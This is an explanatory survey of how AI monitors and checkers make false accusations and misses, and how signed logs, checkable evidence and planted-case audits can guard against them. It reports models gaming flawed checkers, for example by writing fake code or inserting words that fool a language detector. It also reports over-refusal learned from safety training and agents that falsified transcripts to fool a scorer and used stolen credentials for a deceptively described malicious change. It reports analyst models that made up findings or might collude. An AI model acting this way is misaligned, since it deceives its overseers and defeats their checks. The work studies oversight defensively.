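Suppose an overseer gives a reward of 1 to each run it clears and 0 to each run it accuses. Let f again be the false accusation rate and m the miss rate. An innocent run earns 1 − f on average, because the overseer wrongly accuses a share f of such runs. A guilty run earns m on average, because it gets a reward only when the overseer misses the misconduct. The gap between good and bad conduct is therefore

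J = (1 − f) − m = 1 − f − m

Youden's index, J, is the probability that an overseer flags a guilty run minus the probability that it flags an innocent one. A perfect overseer would produce a gap of 1, so J is the factor by which errors shrink the gap. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automated rewards, applies J to AI training. The formula holds when errors are random and their probability depends only on whether the run is innocent or guilty. The effect resembles the way errors weaken deterrence in law enforcement.

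If J is positive, training still favours good conduct, but more slowly. If J is zero, the rewards contain no information, and if it is negative, training favours misconduct. Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs. They flipped correct rewards at random and trained the model five times for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems at the first attempt.

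| Correct programs rejected (f) | Wrong programs accepted (m) | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that misses harm learning more than false accusations do at equal J. Their main evidence is the two rows with a J of 0.3, which differ by only 1.4 percentage points. J also doesn't predict every outcome. In another experiment they review, Qwen2.5-7B tolerated flipped rewards on 40% of maths questions with little loss, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4.

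### One accusation among eight runs

Many developers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several runs of the same task. It gives each run the score

score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and then makes runs with positive scores more likely and runs with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a well-behaved agent attempts a task eight times, and the overseer accuses 6% of innocent runs at random. The chance that it accuses at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.94⁸, or 39%. When it does, it usually accuses exactly one. The rewards are then seven 1s and a 0, with an average of 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the accused run gets a normalized score of −2.6 and the others get about +0.4. If the overseer had cleared all eight, every score would have been zero and the agent would not have changed. The update is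 therefore pure noise, and it pushes the agent away from whatever the accused run happened to contain.

A single guilty run among seven innocent ones would also score −2.6, so the false accusation has the same effect on training as a true one. Dividing by the standard deviation makes isolated accusations count for more. If the overseer accused four of the eight runs, each accused run would score only −1.

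Gupta and Joshi describe two variants of GRPO that would handle this case differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the lone accused run would score −0.875. DAPO discards groups in which every run has the same reward. If the verdict is the only reward, DAPO would discard the 61% of groups that the overseer judged correctly and train the agent only on the 39% that contain a false accusation.

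Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards also limits the conclusion that misses are worse than false accusations. According to Rad and colleagues, the average gap in score between good and bad runs is J divided by this standard deviation. Suppose 99% of an agent's runs are innocent and the groups are large. A perfect overseer produces a gap of 10.1. A 5% miss rate reduces the gap to 9.8, but a 5% false accusation rate reduces it to 4.0, because false accusations add a lot of variation to rewards that would otherwise be nearly identical.

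By this formula, at equal J, misses do more harm than false accusations when most runs are bad, and less when most are good. The model in Rad and colleagues' experiment was wrong roughly 80% of the time even after its best training. Agents that seldom misbehave have mostly good runs, so the survey's conclusion probably doesn't apply to them when errors are random.

### A critic that missed nothing

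In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) describe a critic that caught every violation but was useless as a reward. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on simulated customer-service tasks with procedural rules, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Because the model was failing the tasks, every run got the same reward for success, and the model had to learn from penalties for breaking the rules.

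In one version, the penalties came from a fixed rule, a short program that recognises violations exactly. In the other two, the critic was the same model as the one being trained, and either changed along with it or stayed frozen. Li and Shi trained each version three times.

| Source of the penalties | Violations per run | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.38 | 33% |
| Critic that changed during training | 0.94 | 0% |
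| Frozen critic | 0.93 | 0% |

Li and Shi blame the critic's false-positive rate of about 6%, because the frozen critic, whose standards could not have drifted, also failed. This explanation is plausible but not proven. With no misses and a 6% false accusation rate, J would be 0.94, which predicts only slightly slower learning. The effect may have been larger because nearly every run contained a violation, so false accusations may have supplied much of the difference between runs.

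The critic's precision was 0.94, so 6% of its accusations were false. The share of innocent cases it accused could be higher or lower. The fixed rule didn't succeed reliably either. The spread of its results matches one training run that succeeded completely and two that failed. Li and Shi didn't vary the critic's error rate, so their experiment can't identify a rate at which false accusations make training fail.

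A second experiment, on airline customer service, supports the view that a critic can be good at detecting failures but still provide a poor reward for training. The critic predicted failed runs much better than fixed rules did, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and catch rate) of 0.63 against 0.23. But when Li and Shi trained a model on the critic's verdicts, the model's average task reward fell from 0.01 to zero. Training on task outcomes alone raised average task reward from 0.09 to 0.50.

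Penalties can also teach a system to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. When they penalised a model for failed steps in mathematical proofs and gave it no reward for finishing a proof, its success rate fell to nearly zero in all three training runs. The easiest way to avoid errors was not to attempt the proof. Those penalties were for real errors, but false accusations against ordinary work would presumably make inaction even more attractive, because even a careful agent could avoid them only by doing less.

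### Errors that a system can learn from

A system can't learn to avoid random accusations, because nothing it does makes them more or less likely. But systematic ones depend on some feature of the run, such as its format or wording, and training can change how often that feature appears.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built systematic errors into an otherwise perfect checker and trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One version of the checker rejected correct answers that contained a common piece of mathematical notation. The models stopped using the notation and then learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker.

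A harsher checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to fool the checker by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models went on to improve at arithmetic, so anyone who looked only at their accuracy would have seen a delay but missed these unwanted habits.

Systematic misses did far more damage. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", a model learned to write imitation code that output an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 0.6% with this checker and 85.6% with a perfect one. This is a better reason to fear misses than the comparison at equal J, because a system that finds an exploitable miss can earn full rewards for bad work. Not every lenient checker has such a loophole, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training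 did not amplify the errors of program tests that were naturally too lenient.

False accusations can also do lasting harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers, of which 38.5% were correct. Repairing such errors during training raised the model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also describe a checker that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. Training with that checker would discourage a model's best work. If an overseer rejects everything in some area, the rewards there are all the same and the system learns nothing from them.

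### Learning to look innocent

If an overseer accuses a system based on how its conduct looks, training on those accusations rewards the system for looking innocent. Suppose an overseer accuses a coding agent whenever it sees the agent open a password file, even when the task requires it. The agent can then get the same increase in reward by refusing such tasks, finding a legitimate alternative, or opening the file in a way the overseer doesn't notice.

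OLMo's trick with the language detector is a small example of the third response. Related evidence comes from overseers that score each step of a model's reasoning. In a 2026 experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model trained against such an overseer lost 43% of its gain in reward when the researchers rephrased its answers. Much of what the model had learned was to use wording that the overseer scored highly.

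Safety training provides indirect evidence of the first response, refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training models to refuse harmful requests also made them refuse more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer in meaning to the phrases that triggered refusals. These models evidently learned to refuse requests that resembled harmful ones as well as requests that were harmful.

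False accusations of misconduct may teach an agent to hide what it does, but this is still conjecture, because none of these experiments trained an agent on such accusations and then measured concealment. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, and most of the tasks were mathematical. If the conjecture is right, accusations could fall either because an agent's conduct has improved or because the agent has become harder to oversee.

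### Blocked and interrupted work

After deployment, a false accusation more often blocks one of the system's actions or ends its whole run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a classifier that decides whether a coding agent may act without asking its user. According to gu-log (2026), which restates Anthropic's figures, the full classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, and its first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%. At the 0.4% rate, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions has a 33% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if errors are independent.

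OpenAI tested its reviewer on requests that users had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them and blocked the rest. Some of these blocks may have been justified, because people approve too many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands that researchers had inserted, while the classifier stopped 89%. Occasional wrongful blocks seem acceptable given that difference.

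The harm a false accusation does depends on what happens next. OpenAI instructs a blocked agent to find a safer way or to stop and ask the user. The delay may be a few seconds if the user is present, but it can last all night if nobody is. Frequent false alarms also lead users to bypass the overseer. OpenAI therefore accepted that its code reviewer would miss somewhat more real faults so that it would report fewer false ones. Outsiders can also deliberately provoke false alarms, much as they can induce agents to refuse harmless tasks, according to *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026).

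An overseer can ruin a run without blocking anything. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether an agent was about to fail. The critic rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, this reduced MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% at best, so the critic must have spoiled at least about two fifths of the runs that would have succeeded. GLM-4.7's success rate fell by at most four percentage points on the same questions.

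Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. Intervention increases success only if pr is greater than (1 − p)d, or equivalently if

p > d / (r + d)

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and spoiled about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d), so it would help only if more than 82% of runs were failing. About 89% were, and in the full test the success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6%. A shutdown rescues no runs and spoils every good one, so it never increases success by this measure. It can be justified only by the damage it prevents, and shutting down an innocent system prevents no damage.

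Agents that can read an accusation may also spoil correct work by trying to respond to it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (2026) gave agents mistaken complaints about code that worked. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite broke the code in 28% of cases and the stronger Gemini 4.0 Argon in 9%. Both rates fell to zero when the agents wrote down what they had checked before reading the complaint. Agents that were simply told to stand firm ignored real faults as well. The complaints came from simulated users, but an agent would probably respond similarly to a critic it was instructed to satisfy.

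### Wrong findings about a model

False accusations can also give a developer a wrong idea of a model's character. If a judge falsely accuses 5% of honest transcripts, an evaluation of a perfectly honest model will show dishonesty in about 5% of its transcripts. The developer can correct for this only if it knows the judge's error rate on that model.

How often a system is falsely accused may change from one version to the next. Chen and colleagues' restaurant experiment suggests that a new model could draw more accusations merely by describing its work in more detail. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) offers limited evidence that a judge's errors vary with the agent it judges. When one judge could read coding agents' reports on their own work, its rate of wrongful approvals changed by between −20 and +11 points, depending on the agent. The samples were small, and two other judges showed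 no clear variation. Wrongful approvals are also the opposite error from false accusations, so it is an inference that false accusations vary in the same way.

A wrong finding can affect training after the evaluation ends. If the developer trains the next model to correct a fault the current one doesn't have, the training will probably target the innocent behaviour that the judge mistook for misconduct.

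## Evidence that an overseer cannot make up

A principal can avoid much of this damage by acting on an accusation only if it comes with a witness, a concrete item that a third party can check. The check also needs a fixed limit, such as ten minutes of a reviewer's time. Otherwise, an overseer could support every accusation with hundreds of pages of analysis, and the principal would have to read them all or take the overseer's word. Economists recommend requiring hard evidence because it removes the incentive to frame the innocent. The requirement also protects a system against honest mistakes, since an overseer that has misread a log will often have no witness that passes the check.

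### Valid critiques

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns this principle into a precise rule for comparing AI models on mathematical problems that people can no longer grade reliably. A person may be unable to check a 50-page proof but can often check whether one step follows from the step before. Under the rule, the critic has to find the error, and the verifier, who can be a person or a model, only has to decide whether it is real.

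A critique consists of a claim and a witness, w, against an answer, a, to a question, q. A verifier V with budget B examines the witness and returns one of three results:

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = upheld, rejected or unresolved

A critique is valid only if the verifier returns "upheld", so a critic gains nothing from a witness that is too hard to check. Marro and colleagues also require the verifier to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness. Every valid critique then identifies a real problem, but an answer that survives may still be wrong. In their experiment, GPT-5.4 judged that 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other. At least one answer in each of those pairs must have been wrong.

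A critic can claim incorrectness, ill-posedness or obscurity. Incorrectness means that the answer contains a specific error, and the witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. Ill-posedness means that the question is defective, perhaps because it has two incompatible readings. Obscurity means that nobody can check the answer within the budget, and the witness identifies the gap, such as an undefined symbol or an unjustified step. The answer's author loses if the verifier upholds a claim of incorrectness or obscurity. A valid claim of ill-posedness removes the question from the contest.

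Penalising obscurity makes sense in a contest, because it discourages answers that nobody can follow. But a principal that treated obscure work as misconduct would make many false accusations. In the PROVE experiments, for example, most of the work that agents could not verify was correct. A valid claim of obscurity is a good reason to ask the system for more detail, not to punish it.

In Marro and colleagues' method, the critic and the answer's author can first debate a disputed claim for up to five turns each, and either can concede early. Judge models that had no part in the debate then vote, and a unanimous verdict stands. Otherwise, human experts review the claim, its witness and the debate. The results exclude disputes that the experts cannot resolve. Eight models wrote 352 questions and 2,464 answers to one another's questions, and the human reviews took about 90 hours.

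A critic wins if the verifier upholds even one material error, so the rule could reward making many weak claims. If each invented claim had a 2% chance of getting past the judges, a critique with 20 of them would succeed 33% of the time. Marro and colleagues therefore reject critiques with too many claims, although no critic in their experiment tried to win this way.

The procedure depends heavily on sound judges, and judges can all agree and still be wrong, as the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw showed. When Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth, it agreed with the eight models' critiques 88% to 96% of the time, so some critiques were probably wrong. They also let each model replace the human adjudicators, and the rankings barely changed, even with the much weaker GPT-3.5 as the judge. That is encouraging, but an accused system needs a correct verdict in its own case, and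 a ranking averages over many disputes, so it can stay the same when a judge gets some of them wrong.

### A failing test as a witness

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that returns the last n items of a list in their original order. The specification says that n is zero or a positive whole number and that the function should return an empty list when n is zero. The agent writes this in Python:

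`def last(items, n): return items[-n:]`

Suppose `last(items, n)` should return the last n items of a list, and its code returns `items[-n:]`. This works when n is 2, because `items[-2:]` in Python means everything from the second-last item onwards. When n is 0, the function returns the whole list, because `items[-0:]` is the same as `items[0:]`. A critic reports the fault with a witness, the call `last([3, 5, 8], 0)`, which should return an empty list but returns `[3, 5, 8]`. The principal can run this test in a fraction of a second without trusting the critic or following its explanation.

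Running the test also exposes some false accusations. If the critic claims that the function crashes when n is larger than the list's length, the principal can run `last([3, 5, 8], 5)`. It returns `[3, 5, 8]`, so the claim is false. The critic could fairly make an ill-posedness claim instead, because the specification doesn't say what the function should do when the list is too short.

A test can fail even though the program is correct. A critic might claim that `last([3, 5, 8], 2)` should return `[8, 5]`. The function returns `[5, 8]`, so the test fails, but the critic invented the requirement to reverse the order. The critic could also test the function with n = −1, which the specification doesn't allow. A failing test is therefore hard evidence of what a program does, but it is hard evidence of a fault only if the specification allows the input and requires the expected result.

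The principal has to run the test and check those two conditions. In the debate experiments, judges made up failing inputs, and nobody ran the test or checked the conditions for those inputs.

### Automatic checks on cited evidence

A principal can apply similar checks to accusations about an agent's conduct, provided it has its own copy of the agent's log.

| Automatic check | False accusations it exposes | False accusations that pass |
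|---|---|---|
| Match each quotation to the log exactly | Those with invented or altered quotations | Those with genuine words taken out of context |
| Run the cited command again | Those with invented or misread results | Those that misrepresent why the agent ran the command |
| Reproduce the reported failure | Those about faults that do not exist | Those with a made-up requirement, or that blame the wrong system |

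Matching quotations takes the least work of these checks. A program searches the log for the quoted words and rejects the accusation if they are missing. It should also check which entry the words come from and who wrote them. Otherwise an overseer could quote a malicious webpage that the agent read and attribute the words to the agent.

A genuine quotation can still mislead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It describes one agent that recognised the others' activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it. An overseer that quoted only the agent's remark about malicious activity could make it sound like a confession. Showing the surrounding entries with each quotation would help in this case, but the entry that clears an agent may be thousands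 of lines away. The principal could have a second model search for such entries, and apply the same matching rule to that model's quotations.

Requiring overseers to quote evidence may also encourage false accusations, as the AutoMonitor-Bench results suggest. A meta-verifier can judge whether the quoted words support the accusation, but its judgment is still soft evidence because it is another model's opinion.

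Running a command again requires a copy of the agent's environment as it was at the time, because files may have changed and some commands are unsafe to repeat on a live system, such as those that delete data or send messages. A fault that appears only occasionally is also hard to reproduce. If it occurs in one run out of ten, ten attempts have a 35% chance of missing it, and it takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Failing to reproduce a fault leaves the accusation unproven, but it doesn't show that the overseer invented it.

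When a failure is real, the principal still has to find out who caused it. For a code change, it can run the same test on the previous version. If both versions fail, the accused agent didn't introduce the fault. This check would have cleared the Java programmer in the earlier example if the reviewer had blamed the change for a weakness that was already there.

These checks could greatly improve precision. In the earlier example, the monitor made 950 true accusations and 4,950 false ones. If the checks removed 95% of the false accusations and 10% of the true ones, about 250 false and 855 true accusations would remain. Precision would rise from 16% to 78%, but the number of guilty runs missed would rise from 50 to 145. Both effects depend on how often real misconduct leaves evidence that the overseer could not have made up, and some kinds rarely do.

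### Charges about intent

Suppose an agent deletes a test file. The log can prove the deletion, but no automatic check can establish whether the agent was hiding a failure or tidying up. The agent's written reasoning may help, though it could be incomplete or misleading. So even when there is hard evidence of what the agent did, there usually isn't hard evidence that it was sabotage, because that depends on the agent's purpose.

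*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes the same problem in networks of computers as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Its example is a shared storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. A fault detector cannot expose a user who selfishly contributes nothing if the rules allow it, but it can use the log to prove that a user contributed less than a required minimum.

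A principal can forbid agents to delete tests without permission. The overseer then has to prove only that an agent deleted a test and did not have permission. The rule also applies to agents that delete tests for innocent reasons, so breaking it should not count as proof of sabotage.

### Logs that clear an innocent machine

Haeberlen and colleagues designed PeerReview for networks of computers whose owners may not trust one another. It guarantees that no correct machine exposes another correct machine as faulty. A faulty machine can still make false accusations against any other, but correct machines accept an accusation only if it comes with proof they can check themselves.

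Each machine keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. It also computes a hash for each entry, a short value that in practice changes whenever the data changes. For entry k, the hash is

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

Here H is the hash function, s_k is the entry's number, t_k is its type, c_k is its content, and ‖ joins items together. Each hash depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. The machine signs its latest entry number and hash and sends them with each message. If it later rewrites its log, the new hashes will not match the ones it signed, and anyone who kept a signed hash can prove that the machine tampered with the log.

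Signatures also prevent a machine from inventing messages, because a log entry for a received message must include the sender's signature, which only the sender can produce. The receiver signs an acknowledgment, so it cannot later deny that the message arrived.

A case adapted from the paper shows how this protects the accused. A server has 10 units of storage to lend. Machine C requests 5 and receives them. Machine A then requests 8, and the server correctly makes it wait. A has no record of C's request, so the server appears to be withholding storage that it has.

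An auditor can settle the matter by replaying the server's log, which contains C's signed request. It starts a reference copy of the server's software from an earlier saved state and feeds in the recorded messages. The copy also gives C its 5 units and makes A wait. The outputs match, so the auditor has no proof of a fault. If the server had broken the rules, the copy's output would have differed from the log, and any other machine could have confirmed the fault by repeating the replay.

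PeerReview distinguishes suspicion from proof. A machine that fails to respond becomes "suspected", and the others can stop interacting with it. It can clear itself by responding, since a slow connection can make a machine that is working properly seem unresponsive. A machine becomes "exposed" only when there is proof against it, and it stays exposed.

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on file servers, among other applications. With two auditors per server, each server's capacity fell to about a third, because it also had to replay the work of two others. Using fewer auditors reduces this load but increases the risk that all the auditors of a faulty machine are faulty too, in which case its misconduct may escape detection. It does not increase the risk of a false exposure.

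The guarantee doesn't cover false information from outside the network. If a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, the log will record a gale, and the replay will match the log.

### Proof that the accuser cannot produce alone

Asymmetric fingerprinting, which cryptographers introduced in 1996, deals with an accuser who has everything needed to frame the accused. A merchant sells digital data, such as pictures, and makes a slightly different copy for each buyer. If an illegal copy appears, the differences identify the buyer who received it. But the merchant also knows what that buyer's copy looks like, so he could have released it himself. Pfitzmann and Waidner explain in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* that he finds nothing in the illegal copy "that he could not have made up himself".

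In an asymmetric scheme, the buyer contributes a secret during the sale, and the merchant never sees the finished copy. The merchant can extract a proof of guilt only if he later finds that copy in circulation. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000) compare the proof to a signed statement, "I redistributed", that only the identified buyer could have computed. The merchant therefore can't complete an accusation without something that came from the buyer.

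Pfitzmann and Waidner require that an honest arbiter never find an honest buyer guilty, whatever the other parties do, provided the buyer keeps her copy and secrets private. They are willing to weaken the merchant's protection in some versions but not the buyer's, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than some lost revenue. The proof shows only whose copy is in circulation. A thief may have stolen it from the buyer, and a court would have to consider that separately.

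Some schemes need the buyer to take part in the trial, which is a problem if she has died or forgotten her password. In others, the merchant can convince an arbiter with the proof alone. These would suit AI oversight better, because the accused agent's run has often ended by the time anyone examines the accusation.

### What carries over to AI models

Signed logs work the same way whether a person, a program or a language model produces the entries, so they are easy to use with AI overseers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and information about an agent's tools for investigators. To protect the accused system as well, the principal should keep the logs where neither that system nor the overseer can write to them.

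Asymmetric fingerprinting suggests a further safeguard. The software that carries out an agent's actions could sign each one with a key that the overseer doesn't have, so the overseer could not forge an action. The agent would be a poor place to store the key, because an overseer that reads the agent's whole conversation would see it. AI agents can use signatures, though. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents began to sign their messages after trouble with impersonators on their message board, and 19 identities had published keys by the end of 13 July.

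Replay is harder. PeerReview requires that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, so Haeberlen and colleagues record the sources of randomness, such as the starting value of a random number generator and the time of each event. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and small differences in how hardware does arithmetic can change a choice even when the random numbers are the same. If each token (a word or part of a word) had a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a replay of a 1,000-token answer would differ somewhere 63% of the time. An auditor who treated every difference as proof of tampering would then wrongly condemn most genuine records.

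Even an exact replay would not show whether an AI agent had behaved well. In PeerReview, the reference software defines correct behaviour. Nobody has a reference model that always behaves correctly, so an auditor could only replay the accused model. If that model had sabotaged its task, it would do so again, and the outputs would match. Replay could still help show that an overseer had invented a confession, since the model would be unlikely to produce it from the same inputs.

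The principal can instead record the model's words as inputs and replay only the ordinary software around it, such as commands, file changes and tests. PeerReview allows this because its users choose which parts of a system to check. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest that auditors can check a log against formal rules, where these exist, without replaying anything. An auditor could prove this way that an AI agent changed a protected file, but not that it gave bad advice.

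### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was an unplanned but severe test of several of these ideas. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had used to coordinate.

The agents under investigation had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, more than 7%. They believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating on a test, and they wanted to be able to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher, because the AI classifier that searched for them missed several known cases.

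The agents wrote the false entries to make themselves look innocent, and there is no evidence that they tried to frame anyone. But the entries would have passed some of the checks above. A quotation from one would match the log exactly. A hash chain would not have exposed them either, because it reveals only later changes, and these entries were false from the start. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had changed its earlier entries, though they could not rule it out.

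Comparing two separate records offers better protection. To check how complete the set of transcripts was, the investigators chose 100 messages from the board at random and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. The analyst found the action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more, which showed that the set was nearly complete. The same method can test whether a transcript is genuine, because a falsified account of a message has to match the copy on the board to go unnoticed. It works only for actions that leave a trace in both places, and only if the agents haven't altered both.

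The investigators relied on analysts built on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the work. These analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check thoroughly. One analyst made up several differences between two sets of transcripts and reported them. If the investigators had believed it, they might have wrongly suspected a problem with OpenAI's records. A program that compared the two sets could have shown that the differences weren't real. Another analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

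The analysts were also often too charitable. Automatic checks would probably have missed this error, because every quotation in an overly charitable account could be genuine. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst was more lenient still, suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

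Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts had deceived them. The analysts were GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack, and those agents had joined in activity they knew to be unwanted. The investigators worried that reading the transcripts might make the analysts more likely to collude with the agents they were studying. They did not notice any analyst lying, but were not confident they would have detected it.

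They also had trouble checking individual claims by hand, because messages and fragments of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. Marro and colleagues' rule works best when a verifier can check a witness from a short excerpt, and much of the evidence in this case needed more context than that.

Albergotti concludes that using AI to monitor AI currently falls short. The investigation supports that view where the analysts had to judge what an agent's conduct meant, but they did better on questions with checkable answers. With their help, the investigators estimated when each action in the transcripts took place. OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates for those were within seconds or a few minutes of them. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people could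 not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI.

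## Testing and auditing the overseer

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rule out that their AI analysts had deceived them, partly because nobody knew most of the right answers in advance. A principal can avoid this problem by secretly planting cases with known answers in the overseer's ordinary work. The principal can then measure how often the overseer is wrong, even about kinds of misconduct that leave no checkable evidence.

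### How an audit with planted cases works

Suppose the company in the earlier example wants to test the monitor that watches its coding agent. It could proceed as follows:

1. It collects innocent runs, which people have read closely or which offered no opportunity for misconduct. These measure false accusations.
2. It produces guilty runs, for example by instructing an agent to misbehave and then deleting the instruction from the log. These measure misses.
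3. It adds both kinds to the monitor's normal queue a few at a time, with the same format and prompt as real runs, so that the monitor cannot tell them apart.
4. It records the monitor's verdicts and reasons, and prevents accusations against planted runs from triggering the usual response.
5. Someone reads every accusation against a planted innocent run to confirm that the run really was innocent.

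The company needs more innocent runs to demonstrate a lower false accusation rate. If the rate is f and errors are independent, the chance of no false accusations in n innocent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. So 3,000 innocent runs without a false accusation would show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.1%. The table gives the number of innocent runs needed if the monitor makes zero, one or three false accusations.

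| Rate to rule out | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 153 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 |

A good monitor can easily fail such an audit. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 innocent runs without a false accusation. That chance rises to 46% if the audit covers 7,752 runs and allows up to three false accusations. Larger audits that allow more errors are less likely to fail good monitors, but reading even 3,000 runs at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

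Near-copies of the same run don't count as separate cases. If n runs come in groups of k similar ones, and errors within a group have correlation ρ, the runs are worth roughly

n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 30 tasks, 100 versions of each and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 runs are worth about 275. A clean result would then support only a rate below about 1.1%.

The audit needs fewer guilty runs, because miss rates are usually much higher than 0.1%. If the monitor catches 80 of 100 guilty runs, its miss rate is 20%, give or take 8 percentage points. But the guilty runs have to cover different kinds of misconduct. In one experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a program checked whether the numbers in scientific reports matched their sources. It caught all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results files or logs, but none of the 25 in which the report,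 results file and log all contained the same false result. An audit that planted only inconsistent reports would have found no misses.

### Making planted cases innocent and realistic

The fifth step matters because mislabelled runs inflate the measured false accusation rate, as they would in the part of MALT that METR only presumes to be benign. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes the same problem. When someone read the auditor's accusations against supposedly clean reports and datasets, some identified real defects accidentally introduced while the items were being made.

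Some audits can be designed so that any accusation the overseer makes is certain to be false. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method that looks for patterns in a model's mistakes, such as more errors on a certain type of question. The researchers shuffled the mistakes at random among the questions, so any pattern the method then reported had to be false. On one benchmark, 3.7% to 8.4% of shuffles, depending on the method's settings, still produced at least one false pattern that survived a second check on separate data.

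Planted innocent cases should include some that look suspicious. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six AI agents each completed a step and filed a report. A separate auditor model read the reports and had to name the step where a fault had entered, if there was one. When there was no fault and no agent raised an alarm, the auditor accused nobody in 7,996 episodes. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34% of fault-free episodes with one model running the supply chain, and in 63% with another. Testing the auditor only on episodes without alarms would have suggested that it almost never makes false accusations.

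The task description also has to match real use. In another experiment in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, an auditor read programs that each carried out one step of a scientific calculation. When the prompt opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 69% of the correct programs at least once in eight readings, sometimes because a single step did not solve the whole problem. When the prompt presented the step as the task, the auditor flagged 36% of the same programs. The share of faulty programs it flagged also fell, from 88% to 73%.

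Earlier work in the same conversation can change how readily an overseer reports errors. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check correct solutions to maths problems. With no earlier conversation, the models wrongly reported errors in 19%, 23% and 69% of cases. When the conversation already contained a finished audit and repair of a different solution, the false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of similar length. The models reported errors less readily, but showed no detectable improvement in telling right solutions from wrong ones. If an overseer normally keeps its conversation history, an audit that starts a new conversation for every case could therefore overstate its false accusations and understate its misses.

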